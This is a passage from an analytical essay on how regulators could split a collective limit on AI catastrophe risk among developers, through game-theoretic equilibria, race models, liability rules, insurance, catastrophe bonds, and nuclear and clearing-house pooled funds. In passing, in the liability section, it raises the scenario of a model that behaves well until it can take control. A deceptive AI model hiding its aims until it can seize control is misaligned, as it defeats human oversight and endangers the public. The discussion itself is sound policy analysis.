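The own-part rule gives the Nash allocation. Under the every-part rule, (20, 0) is an equilibrium too. Developer 2 spends nothing and reaches a level of exactly 10 through developer 1's spending. Developer 1 has twice the level it needs, but it can't cut its spending because developer 2 would then fall below 10.

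If the regulator checks only society's outcome, every acceptable list from which no developer can cut alone is an equilibrium, as in the example with damages of 60 and 40. Self-interest therefore removes waste but doesn't determine how developers share the burden. With ten developers, one could carry the whole burden while the other nine spend nothing, and none could improve its position alone.

### Games in which one player's options depend on the others

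In a generalized Nash game, which Debreu introduced in 1952, each player's options depend on what the others do, whereas in an ordinary game they are fixed. For example, if countries share an emissions cap of 100 and all but one of them emit a total of 70, the remaining country may emit anything from 0 to 30. All three rules above produce games of this kind.

Such games may have no equilibrium because one player's choice can leave another with no action that meets its constraint. Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, describe two countries that both want to emit as much as they can. Country 1 has a limit on its own emissions, say 10, while country 2 must keep the total of both at or below a smaller number, say 6. Country 1 emits 10, so country 2 breaks its limit whatever it does. If each country had to respect both limits, every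 way of dividing 6 between them would be an equilibrium.

*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves that even a two-player game with separate limits can lack an equilibrium. Debreu's existence theorem avoids this by assuming that every player always has some permitted option. Under the Nash allocation rule, self-feasibility guarantees such an option.

An equilibrium is easier to guarantee when all players face the same limit. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that at least one exists if the set of permitted lists of players' choices is convex, closed and bounded, and each player's payoff is continuous and concave in its own choice. There are usually many such equilibria, so Rosen defined a normalized equilibrium to choose among them.

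The idea uses shadow prices. At an equilibrium, each player would gain something if the shared limit became one unit looser and only that player could use the slack. Call player i's gain λᵢ. In general these gains differ between players. Rosen fixes a positive weight rᵢ for each player and keeps only the equilibria at which

r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂ = … = r_Nλ_N.

If the limit is m₁ + m₂ ≥ 10 and safety effort m places a burden of m² on a developer, so that each extra unit is harder than the last, then one unit of slack reduces developer i's burden by about 2mᵢ. With equal weights the condition is m₁ = m₂, so the normalized equilibrium is (5, 5). With weights of 1 and 4 it is m₁ = 4m₂, which gives (8, 2). Rosen proved that, under a strict form of concavity, each choice of weights gives exactly one equilibrium.

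Rosen's method helps much less if actors care about the amount of capital they hold, as Ararat and Feinstein assume. One unit of slack then saves each actor exactly one unit of capital. Every split of 10 satisfies the condition if the weights are equal, but if they differ, the actor with the lower weight must hold all 10 units. The method is then equivalent to the least-total rule with each actor's capital multiplied by its weight.

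A normalized equilibrium may also be bad for the players. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) compares equilibria with the best achievable outcome when players divide a resource of fixed capacity. The worst-case efficiency is zero both for the full set of shared-limit equilibria and for variational equilibria, which correspond to Rosen's with equal weights, so neither guarantees any positive fraction of the best outcome.

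### What happens when everyone must respect everyone's limit

Braouezec and Kiani showed that the every-part rule permits more equilibria than the own-part rule, even though it forbids more. It may therefore not be the safer rule a regulator might expect. They proved that every equilibrium under separate limits remains an equilibrium when each player must respect all the limits. This follows because all the limits already hold at such an equilibrium. Requiring each player to respect all of them only removes options, so a player who had no better option before still has none. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021) independently proved a similar result in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*.

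Removing options can also create equilibria, because it can block a move that a player would otherwise make. In Braouezec and Kiani's example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1 and want their own number to be low. Player 1 must keep the sum at or below 1, and player 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. The only equilibrium is (0, 1/2), because only player 2 has to meet the minimum. If both players must respect both limits, every pair with a sum of 1/2 is an equilibrium, including (1/2, 0), where player 1 alone meets what was player 2's obligation.

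Braouezec and Kiani also state that if each player's cost depends only on its own choice, every equilibrium under the shared limits has the lowest possible total cost. They prove only the converse, that a list with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. The list (20, 0) is a counterexample to their claim, since it is an equilibrium under the every-part rule but costs 20, while (6.67, 6.67) costs 13.33.

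Their theorem doesn't apply to a rule that checks only society's outcome. In the earlier example with damages of 60 and 40, suppose the regulator divides 16 of its 20 units of tolerance equally and keeps 4 in reserve. The Nash allocation is then (52, 32), for a total of 84, but the collective limit requires only 80. If the regulator replaced the separate tests with a single test of society's outcome, either developer could cut its part of the allocation by 4 and still pass.

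Banking regulation involves a similar choice between rules. After a shock, a bank whose ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is too low can raise it by selling risky assets. But large sales push prices down, which lowers the ratios of other banks that hold the same assets and may force them to sell too. In *Strategic foundations of macroprudential regulation* (2022), Braouezec and Kiani compare a rule under which each bank considers only its own ratio with one under which no bank may sell in a way that leaves another below the minimum. The second rule may require a bank to give up its cheapest plan, but an equilibrium exists in nearly all cases, whereas existence under the first rule requires strong conditions.

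*A Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem arising in banking regulation* (2022), also by Braouezec and Kiani, gives one set of sufficient conditions for the first rule. In its model, each bank sells the smallest value of assets that restores its own ratio, and the price of each asset falls in proportion to the total amount sold. The conditions are that no bank's capital would be wiped out even if every bank sold everything, and that markets are deep enough for sales to move prices only moderately. If both hold, an equilibrium exists, and one of the equilibria has the smallest sales for every bank.

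The proof relies on a bank having to sell more when others sell more. By Tarski's theorem, a mapping on a box has a smallest fixed point if raising its inputs never lowers its outputs. For example, if two banks must each sell 10 plus half of what the other sells, and both respond at the same time starting from zero, their sales rise to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approach 20 without passing it. In the capital game, however, a developer needs less capital when others hold more, so developers that respond to each other's capital tend to overshoot the equilibrium.

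### How cuts can break the limit on the way

If the collective limit is m₁ + m₂ ≥ 10 and both developers start at 7, either may cut to 3, because the other's 7 brings the total to 10. If both cut at the same time, each relying on the other to stay at 7, the total falls to 6, below the limit, even though both followed the rule on the information they had.

Having developers move one at a time doesn't solve this under the own-part rule. In the example with spillovers, the developers start at (20, 0), where both parts are acceptable. Developer 1 checks only its own part and cuts its spending to 10. Developer 2's level then falls from 10 to 5, and society's outcome falls from 10 above the limit to 5 below it. Developer 2 must raise its spending to 5, but this lets developer 1 cut to 7.5, and developer 2 falls below its level again. Their spending approaches (6.67, 6.67), but each cut by developer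 1 breaks the collective limit until developer 2 spends more.

With more developers, the swings can be larger. Suppose five developers each need a level of 10, all start at 10, and all respond to the others at the same time. Each unit one developer spends counts as L units for each of the others, and no one can spend less than zero.

| Round | Spending of each, L = 0.5 | Spending of each, L = 0.2 |
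|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.38 |
| Nash allocation | 3.33 | 5.56 |

With L = 0.5 there is exactly one Nash allocation, but the developers never reach it because they alternate forever between spending 10 and spending nothing. With L = 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.25 for five actors, the distance from the allocation shrinks by a fifth each round, as the uniqueness proof implies. But all five still miss their required level every other round, and after the first round each has a level of only 3.6. Spending takes 20 rounds to come within 1% of the allocation of 5.56, which would be five years if developers adjusted every quarter.

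The overshoot occurs because no developer's best response rises when the others spend more. If all of them start at or above the Nash allocation and respond together, they all end up at or below it, and any developer that ends up strictly below fails its own test. The collective limit is guaranteed only while every part is acceptable, so the guarantee can fail on the way to the equilibrium, and a catastrophe during a transition is just as irreversible as any other. Transitions would also be frequent, because each new model changes the risks and therefore the allocation.

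A regulator that can compute the Nash allocation can make the route safe by setting each developer's requirement as its floor. Developers below their floors raise their spending before the others may cut theirs. More capital never makes anyone's part worse, so any list that keeps every developer at or above its floor passes every test, whatever the order of the cuts. From (20, 0), developer 2 would first rise to 6.67, and then developer 1 would drop to 6.67.

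A regulator that can't compute the allocation could approve cuts one at a time, checking before each one that every part would stay acceptable. The limit then holds throughout, as long as the risks themselves don't change. But checking every part brings back all the extra equilibria. From (20, 0), developer 1 would never get approval for any cut, so it would keep carrying the whole burden. From (7, 7), if the regulator checks only the total, the first developer to apply can cut to 3 and the other stays at 7. The order of applications decides the division unless the regulator approves only small cuts in turn. Alternating cuts of 0.5 would end at (5, 5).

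Smaller steps can help even when everyone moves at once. If the five developers with L = 0.5 go only a third of the way to their best response in each round, they spend 10, 6.67, 4.44 and then 3.33, and never drop below the allocation. This works only because they start equal. From (20, 0), even a tiny cut by developer 1 puts developer 2 below its level. Rosen proved a related result for continuous adjustment, which leads to the unique normalized equilibrium under a strict condition. In *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, Flam and Ruszczynski (2008) designed fairly decentralized methods for reaching an equilibrium under joint limits, but found that players still need repeated coordination.

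### When developers also want to be first

So far, each actor's only goal has been to hold as little capital as possible. AI developers also compete for rank, since the first to build a much more capable system may gain a large and lasting advantage.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of a race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins by building the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

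Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

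With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the chance is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. If all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close. For two teams with μ = e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

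Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about information, because their firms can respond to each other. They wrote after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development, and they ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In their model, two firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. Firm i earns

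exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0,

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's.

If the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain a lasting slowdown. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high risk. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so gains more by breaking a slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, so information can intensify competition but can't help anyone enforce restraint.

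The level of risk at which firms would restrain themselves is a serious problem for a regulator. Two equally capable firms gain from moving at the speed of safety, compared with racing forever, only if the effective yearly hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% per year when both race, and safety advances at half of full speed. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5% per year, which is 500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the opening example. The firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to society. Still, a limit near 1 in 10,000 would probably need enforcement.

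Other recent models emphasize the size of the winner's advantage. Investors normally have a reason to wait when a mistake would be very costly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. It also argues that a disaster caused by one developer hurts the others whether or not they raced. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

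Some experiments also provide evidence on rank. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe choices better than attitudes to risk alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race of this type with language models as players. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100, and only the winner then risks a setback from its unsafe choices. The loser keeps what it has earned. Games with such a private risk are better evidence of how rank affects players than of how they would behave if everyone would suffer the disaster.

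Competition for rank doesn't change the Nash allocations, provided the regulator enforces the tests. As long as holding less capital always makes a developer better off, whether by saving money or by moving it up the ranking, its best response is still to hold the least capital that passes the tests. The allocations therefore still meet the collective limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting of the future, the hazard a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Capital requirements can address the hazard, but the contest remains and raises the reward for evading them.

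The contest also changes which requirements developers would accept. In the 2013 model with five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.2/5 = 0.04. If a regulator forced all five to a safety level of 0.99, each would still win a fifth of the time and expect 0.198, nearly five times as much. All five should welcome this equal requirement because it doesn't lower anyone's rank. Unequal requirements can give developers more reason to object. With a collective limit of 10, a developer that cares only about cost loses 2 units if the division is (3, 7) instead of (5, 5). If holding more capital also means finishing second, it may lose the whole prize, so it has much more reason to fight over how the regulator splits society's outcome into parts.

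Rank also gives developers a reason to withhold safety work from each other. In the example with spillovers, each developer spends 6.67 if they share their methods. If developer 1 keeps its methods secret before the regulator sets the requirements, developer 2 must spend 10, while developer 1 still benefits from developer 2's work and needs to spend only 5. Developer 2 has the same incentive, and if both keep their methods secret, each must spend 10. The collective limit still holds, but the developers spend 20 in total instead of 13.33 to reach the same level of safety.

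## What AI developers could post as capital

An AI developer could post money, either its own or an insurer's. It could also post safety effort, such as better security, longer testing or a delay before release. Money can be used to pay for damage after a catastrophe, while safety effort makes the catastrophe less likely. The two therefore enter the regulator's formula at different points, and one can't always replace the other.

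### Where money and effort enter the formula

In an invented example, attackers try to turn the models of developers A and B against the public. Each year, the strongest attack on each developer is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 100, and it succeeds if its strength exceeds the developer's level of defence. A's defence is at 98 and B's is at 99, so A has a 2% chance of failing and B a 1% chance. Either failure causes damage of 1,000, and the two never happen in the same year. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 3%, and the 5% expected shortfall is 3 × 1,000 / 5 = 600.

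If both developers pay money into a common pool, the regulator combines the damage first and then adds the money, as in aggregate-then-allocate. The pool must hold 600, and either A or B could provide all of it, because it makes no difference to the victims whose money it is.

Effort has to enter the calculation before the regulator combines the developers' outcomes, an approach called allocate-then-aggregate. Let xᵢ be developer i's defence minus the strength of the attack, and mᵢ the points of defence the developer adds. The developer fails if xᵢ + mᵢ is below zero. Under this approach, it matters which developer makes the effort. B can add one point, which removes its own 1% risk and lowers the requirement from 600 to 400. Nothing more B does to its own model helps, because the remaining risk comes from A.

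Separate insurance policies pay after the event, but developer A's policy covers only damage that A causes, so it still matters how much coverage each developer holds. Only pooled money fits the aggregate-then-allocate approach.

In this example a point of defence is worth 200 units of money, and a regulator would need an exchange rate like this to accept both. But the two aren't equivalent for the victims. With 600 in the pool, a catastrophe still leaves 400 of the damage unpaid. The pool passes the expected-shortfall test because the worst 5% of cases include two percentage points with no catastrophe, in which the whole 600 is left over: (3 × (−400) + 2 × 600) / 5 = 0. A regulator that wants the pool to pay victims in full would have to apply the worst-case rule and require 1,000.

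### Harm that money cannot make acceptable

The rule that m units of capital lower the requirement by m assumes that some sum can make up for any loss. No sum can make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. If the regulator assigns extinction an infinite cost, self-feasibility fails because no amount of money makes the outcome acceptable, and effort doesn't help unless it removes all chance of extinction. The regulator therefore has to limit the probability of extinction separately, and developers can meet that limit only through effort.

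Mass death that society survives raises a similar problem. At $10 million per death, somewhat less than US agencies use to assess safety rules, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, or about a third of annual US economic output. A payment of that size would mostly move the loss from victims to shareholders or taxpayers, and it would be very hard to collect. In Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that a company whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The company would then have no financial reason to keep the harm from getting worse.

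Money can cover property damage, medical care and lost income after disasters that leave the economy and the courts working. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, as a comparison. The largest developers could probably pay for an AI disaster of that size.

Requiring developers to post money to cover smaller disasters may also lower the risk of larger ones. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring, largely also reduce the risks no insurance policy can cover. This seems right for model theft, since the same security protects against both small and large misuse of a stolen model. The argument is less convincing for a model that behaves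 well until it can take control, because such a model might cause no insurable losses before then.

### Developers whose assets are smaller than the harm

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. If a developer has assets W and faces a probability p of causing harm H, it expects to pay only

p × (the smaller of H and W).

Suppose a developer with assets of $6 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is $60 million. It would turn down a precaution that costs $200 million and removes the risk, although society would gain a net $800 million from it.

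The largest developers are now worth far more than this. The table gives stock market values from Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. For OpenAI, it gives the latest target for the company's private valuation, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

| Company | Value in late 2026 |
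|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.7 trillion |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | $3.3 trillion |
| Amazon | $2.8 trillion |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | $1.9 trillion |
| Anthropic | $1.8 trillion |
| OpenAI (private target) | $1.25 trillion |

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought a sudden liability of $20 billion would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. In mid-2025 Mistral, a French company, was worth about $6 billion and had annualized revenue of about $30 million, while Cohere, a Canadian company, had revenue of about $100 million. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a borderline case because it might have been able to raise the money from investors, but it is clearly no longer borderline.

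A company cannot post its market value as capital, though. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its public offering and a private placement, so posting $20 billion would use about a sixth of that. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Share prices also change quickly. Parekh put Anthropic's value at about $1.2 trillion on November 26, down a third from a week earlier.

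An AI catastrophe would probably make every developer's shares fall just when victims needed the money. A regulator should therefore require capital in something like government bonds, not shares in AI companies.

It would also have to decide what to do about a developer that can't post enough. If the requirement depends on the harm a developer's models could do, a small company with weaker models may be able to meet it. A small company with very dangerous models would need an insurer or a richer partner, or would have to stay out of the market. Weil accepts this result, arguing that a premium the company can't afford steers it away from a risky practice that isn't worth its social cost.

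### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

No one can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes collecting them earlier. Developers would first become strictly liable for certain harms, so victims would not have to prove negligence. If an AI system then caused a harm that the developer could pay for and that was linked to an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

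A simplified calculation shows how large these damages would have to be. Let p be the yearly chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with harm H, and q the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in court. The developer faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages D satisfy

qD = pH, so D = pH/q.

With a harm of $10 trillion and a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, pH is $1 billion per year. The damages for a near miss are then $100 billion if near misses have a 1% chance per year, and $1 trillion if they have a 0.1% chance, which the developer may again be unable to pay. A developer with $6 billion could pay the right amount only if near misses had a chance of at least 17% per year. The proposal therefore requires frequent near misses or rich developers, and Weil agrees that it would not work well where decision-makers expect near misses to be rare.

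Developers might also prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil therefore wants the damages to depend heavily on how much a developer's precautions against one risk also reduce the other. A court would find this very hard to estimate. US law is another obstacle, since it allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law.

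Liability would also not cover some of the harm that counts against a shared budget. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that if one laboratory's advance leads others to move faster and less carefully, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first laboratory liable for the resulting harm.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticized Weil's plan as legally novel and possibly unconstitutional. Trout also considered it too noisy a signal, because a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety work. Trout proposed that the government act as insurer and charge developers in advance. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

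To set the fee, an agency would estimate the cost of various disasters and survey experts each year on how likely they are. Developers would answer too, since they know things the government doesn't. Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each person gives an estimate and also predicts what others will say. Respondents earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, for example if 30% choose "above 1 in 1,000" when the group predicted 20%. When most others answer honestly, a respondent can expect to earn the most by doing the same.

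A developer would still gain from understating the risk if that lowered its fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, relying mostly on independent experts, and fining collusion. These protections seem reasonable, but the estimate will still be poor if the experts know too little about the risk.

It's also unclear how much a developer could save by being safer. Trout recommends setting the fee by effective compute, and the sample survey question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of it. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards. For the safer one to pay less, the survey would have to cover individual developers.

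The fee puts a price on harm to the public, but it is not capital in the sense of Ararat and Feinstein's rule, because it doesn't make an outcome acceptable. Under the Nash rule, a developer cares about that harm only to the extent that it affects whether the developer passes the regulator's test. A correct fee would give the developer a reason to reduce the harm even after passing.

Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research through quadratic funding. In the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A single developer's contribution of $4 million would get no match. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others to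 fund.

### What insurers and investors can cover

Private insurance can cover only the lower range of possible losses. Trout (2025) found no company with total liability and property cover above $20 billion, and noted that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, similarly expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Above that, they think only governments could provide most of the cover, and no institution can insure against extinction.

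Trout and colleagues propose an "AI insurance stack" with eight parts: shared incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, clear contracts, evaluation of each customer, pricing, monitoring, and claims handling. The parts depend on each other. For example, an insurer that excludes failures of an underlying model needs logs that show which model failed, and a technical standard can require companies to keep them. Trout and colleagues think policies that explicitly cover AI agents could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

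The main difficulty for a shared budget is that insurers make money by covering many losses that don't happen together. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of the use of the large models that other companies build on, so a defect in one provider's model could lead to thousands of claims at once. They suggest that insurers exclude such losses for now. This may protect insurers, but it leaves uncovered the correlated failures that a collective limit most needs to address.

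Investors could provide some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version in which investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. This money is capital in the strict sense because, unlike a promise to pay later, it is already set aside when the catastrophe happens.

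The bonds would be expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money per year and want an extra return of four to six times that amount, so the yearly payment would be 10–14% of the sum covered. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would be covered for about $350 million to $500 million in total. At the same rates, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, if there were enough investors to provide it.

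Part of the interest would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so a developer could pay less by being safer. Whether the bond gives the right incentive also depends on what triggers it. A court judgment against the developer is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a certain value, allows fast payment but may not match the actual damage. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids disputes about responsibility, but Reti and Weil recognize that it could weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

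### Making other developers pay

If one developer can't pay, the law could require others to pay instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would do this for developers that contributed to the same model. Victims could claim the full amount from any of them, such as the one that trained the original model or the one that fine-tuned it. That developer could then recover money from the others according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill doesn't require anyone to hold insurance or set money aside, and a rival with an unrelated model would owe nothing.

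Under Friedman's proposal, once the responsible developer had paid all it could, the rest of the industry, including unrelated rivals, would cover the remaining damage, with riskier developers paying larger shares. Friedman argues that this would give companies a reason to monitor each other and share safety tools. The responsible developer would still have an incentive to be careful, because it would lose everything before anyone else paid.

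But Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, the number of parameters in a model, and revenue from AI, which mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its testing would owe as much as before, so the formula would need some direct measure of safety to have the effect he wants.

Sharing liability also adds only a limited amount of money. In a discussion of his own proposal, Weil estimated that making several parties jointly liable would increase the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten. Five equally rich developers can together pay at most five times as much as one, and less if the catastrophe lowers the value of all five companies.

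### The US nuclear industry's shared fund

American nuclear operators have shared liability in this way for decades under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957. The current amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
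| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the fund, equally per reactor | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more |
| All layers | | About $16.3 billion |

The industry's liability ends at the total, and Congress decides what to do about damage above it. Owners pay for the first layer every year, at an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay for the second layer only after an accident, through payments called retrospective premiums. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect.

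No accident has yet required payments from the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million, all from the first layer. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion, while the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

An owner can't lower its share of the second layer by being safer, because every reactor counts the same. The law (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*) allows smaller yearly payments if an owner of several reactors would suffer undue hardship, or if more than one accident happens in a year, but the owner must later pay the difference with interest. Trout (2024) similarly criticized the fees that nuclear operators paid the government for its own guarantee, because the fees depended on a reactor's maximum power and so gave an operator no reason to run it more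 carefully.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage. Insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners cover the remaining $9.5 billion by paying $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else. The prospect of losing its plant gives an owner a strong reason to be careful, and the shared fund adds little to that. But the fund does give owners a financial interest in the safety of each other's reactors, since an accident anywhere costs them all money.

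With five AI developers and equal shares, each would pay a fifth of the damage instead of about 1%, so they would have much more reason to watch one another. But the developer responsible would still pass four-fifths of the cost to its rivals. Unlike a reactor owner, it might also keep the asset that caused the harm, and it could go on selling its other models. An AI fund should therefore make the responsible developer pay first, as Friedman proposes.

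Equal shares also suit reactors better than AI companies. Raising $15 billion from five developers would require $3 billion from each, which is trivial for Alphabet but half of what Mistral was worth in mid-2025. Charging per model instead would raise the question of what counts as one model. The nuclear fund has a small version of this problem, so several small reactors on one site can count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts.

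Payment after the event is probably the feature least worth copying. A reactor can't move abroad, and the regulator may guarantee its owner's payment in return for a claim on the plant and its revenue. An AI developer's main assets are its models, its staff and its investors' confidence, all of which could disappear in the catastrophe it would have to pay for.

### Clearing-house default funds

A clearing house has to pay when a member can't, so it collects two kinds of money from its members in advance. Margin covers the losses that a member's own positions are likely to cause if that member fails, usually with at least 99% confidence. A shared default fund covers losses beyond the margin.

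International standards require the largest and most complex clearing houses to be able to withstand the failure of the two members that would cause the greatest losses in extreme but plausible conditions. Clearing houses commonly size the fund for this case and divide it among members in proportion to their risk. For example, if five members would cause losses of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 beyond their margin in a crisis, the fund needs 90 to cover the largest two. The members would then contribute 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6.

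If the first member fails and causes the full loss of 50 beyond its margin, the clearing house typically uses the money in this order:

1. the failed member's contribution, 30;
2. a layer of the clearing house's own capital, say 5;
3. the other members' contributions, which cover the last 15.

The survivors together contributed 60, so each loses a quarter of its contribution. If the fund runs out, the clearing house can ask the survivors for more, usually up to a limit. After that, it may reduce what it pays to members whose contracts have gained value.

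This happened on a modest scale in 2018, when a Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. The loss exceeded the trader's own money by €114 million. Nasdaq covered €7 million of that from its own capital, and the other members covered the remaining €107 million, though they had not chosen the trader's positions.

A member can lower its contribution by taking less risk, but whether the other members also pay less depends on which member it is. If the first member in the example cuts its possible loss from 50 to 30, the two largest losses add up to 70 instead of 90. The first member's contribution falls from 30 to about 16, and the second's falls from 24 to about 22. But if the smallest member cuts its possible loss from 10 to zero, the fund must still hold 90. The smallest member then pays nothing, and the first member's contribution rises from 30 to about 32,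 even though the system has become safer.

AI developers could copy the order of payment fairly easily. Each developer would post money against its own risk, and rivals would pay only for losses beyond that amount. This is closer to what a regulator should want than the equal nuclear assessments, because a careless developer would pay the most for its own carelessness.

Setting the contributions would be much harder. A clearing house can recalculate a member's risk every day from market prices and sell a failed member's positions to stop further losses. An AI regulator has no such prices, would have to verify safety effort before giving a discount for it, and can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. It also couldn't safely assume that only two developers would fail at once. If five developers had the same flaw and could each cause damage of 100, a fund sized for two failures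 would hold 200 against a loss of 500.

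## Testing the existence and uniqueness conditions on AI developers

Ararat and Feinstein's theorems treat money and safety effort alike, as capital that can make a part acceptable. Whether the theorems apply to AI developers depends on how the regulator measures risk and divides responsibility, how large losses can be, and how far one developer's capital can replace another's. The regulator can choose some of this, but the rest depends on the technology. (The examples in this section are invented unless they come from a named work.)

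### Coherence and the cap on probability

A cap on the probability of disaster isn't coherent, because it works like value-at-risk. A 1% cap, for example, is a 99% value-at-risk test.

Suppose each of two developers has a 0.9% chance per year of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise makes a gain of 1. Each passes the test alone. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so the pair fails. Each developer alone has 1 unit of capital to spare, but together they are short by 999. A Nash rule built on this test would let both developers withdraw their small gains even though together they already exceed the collective limit.

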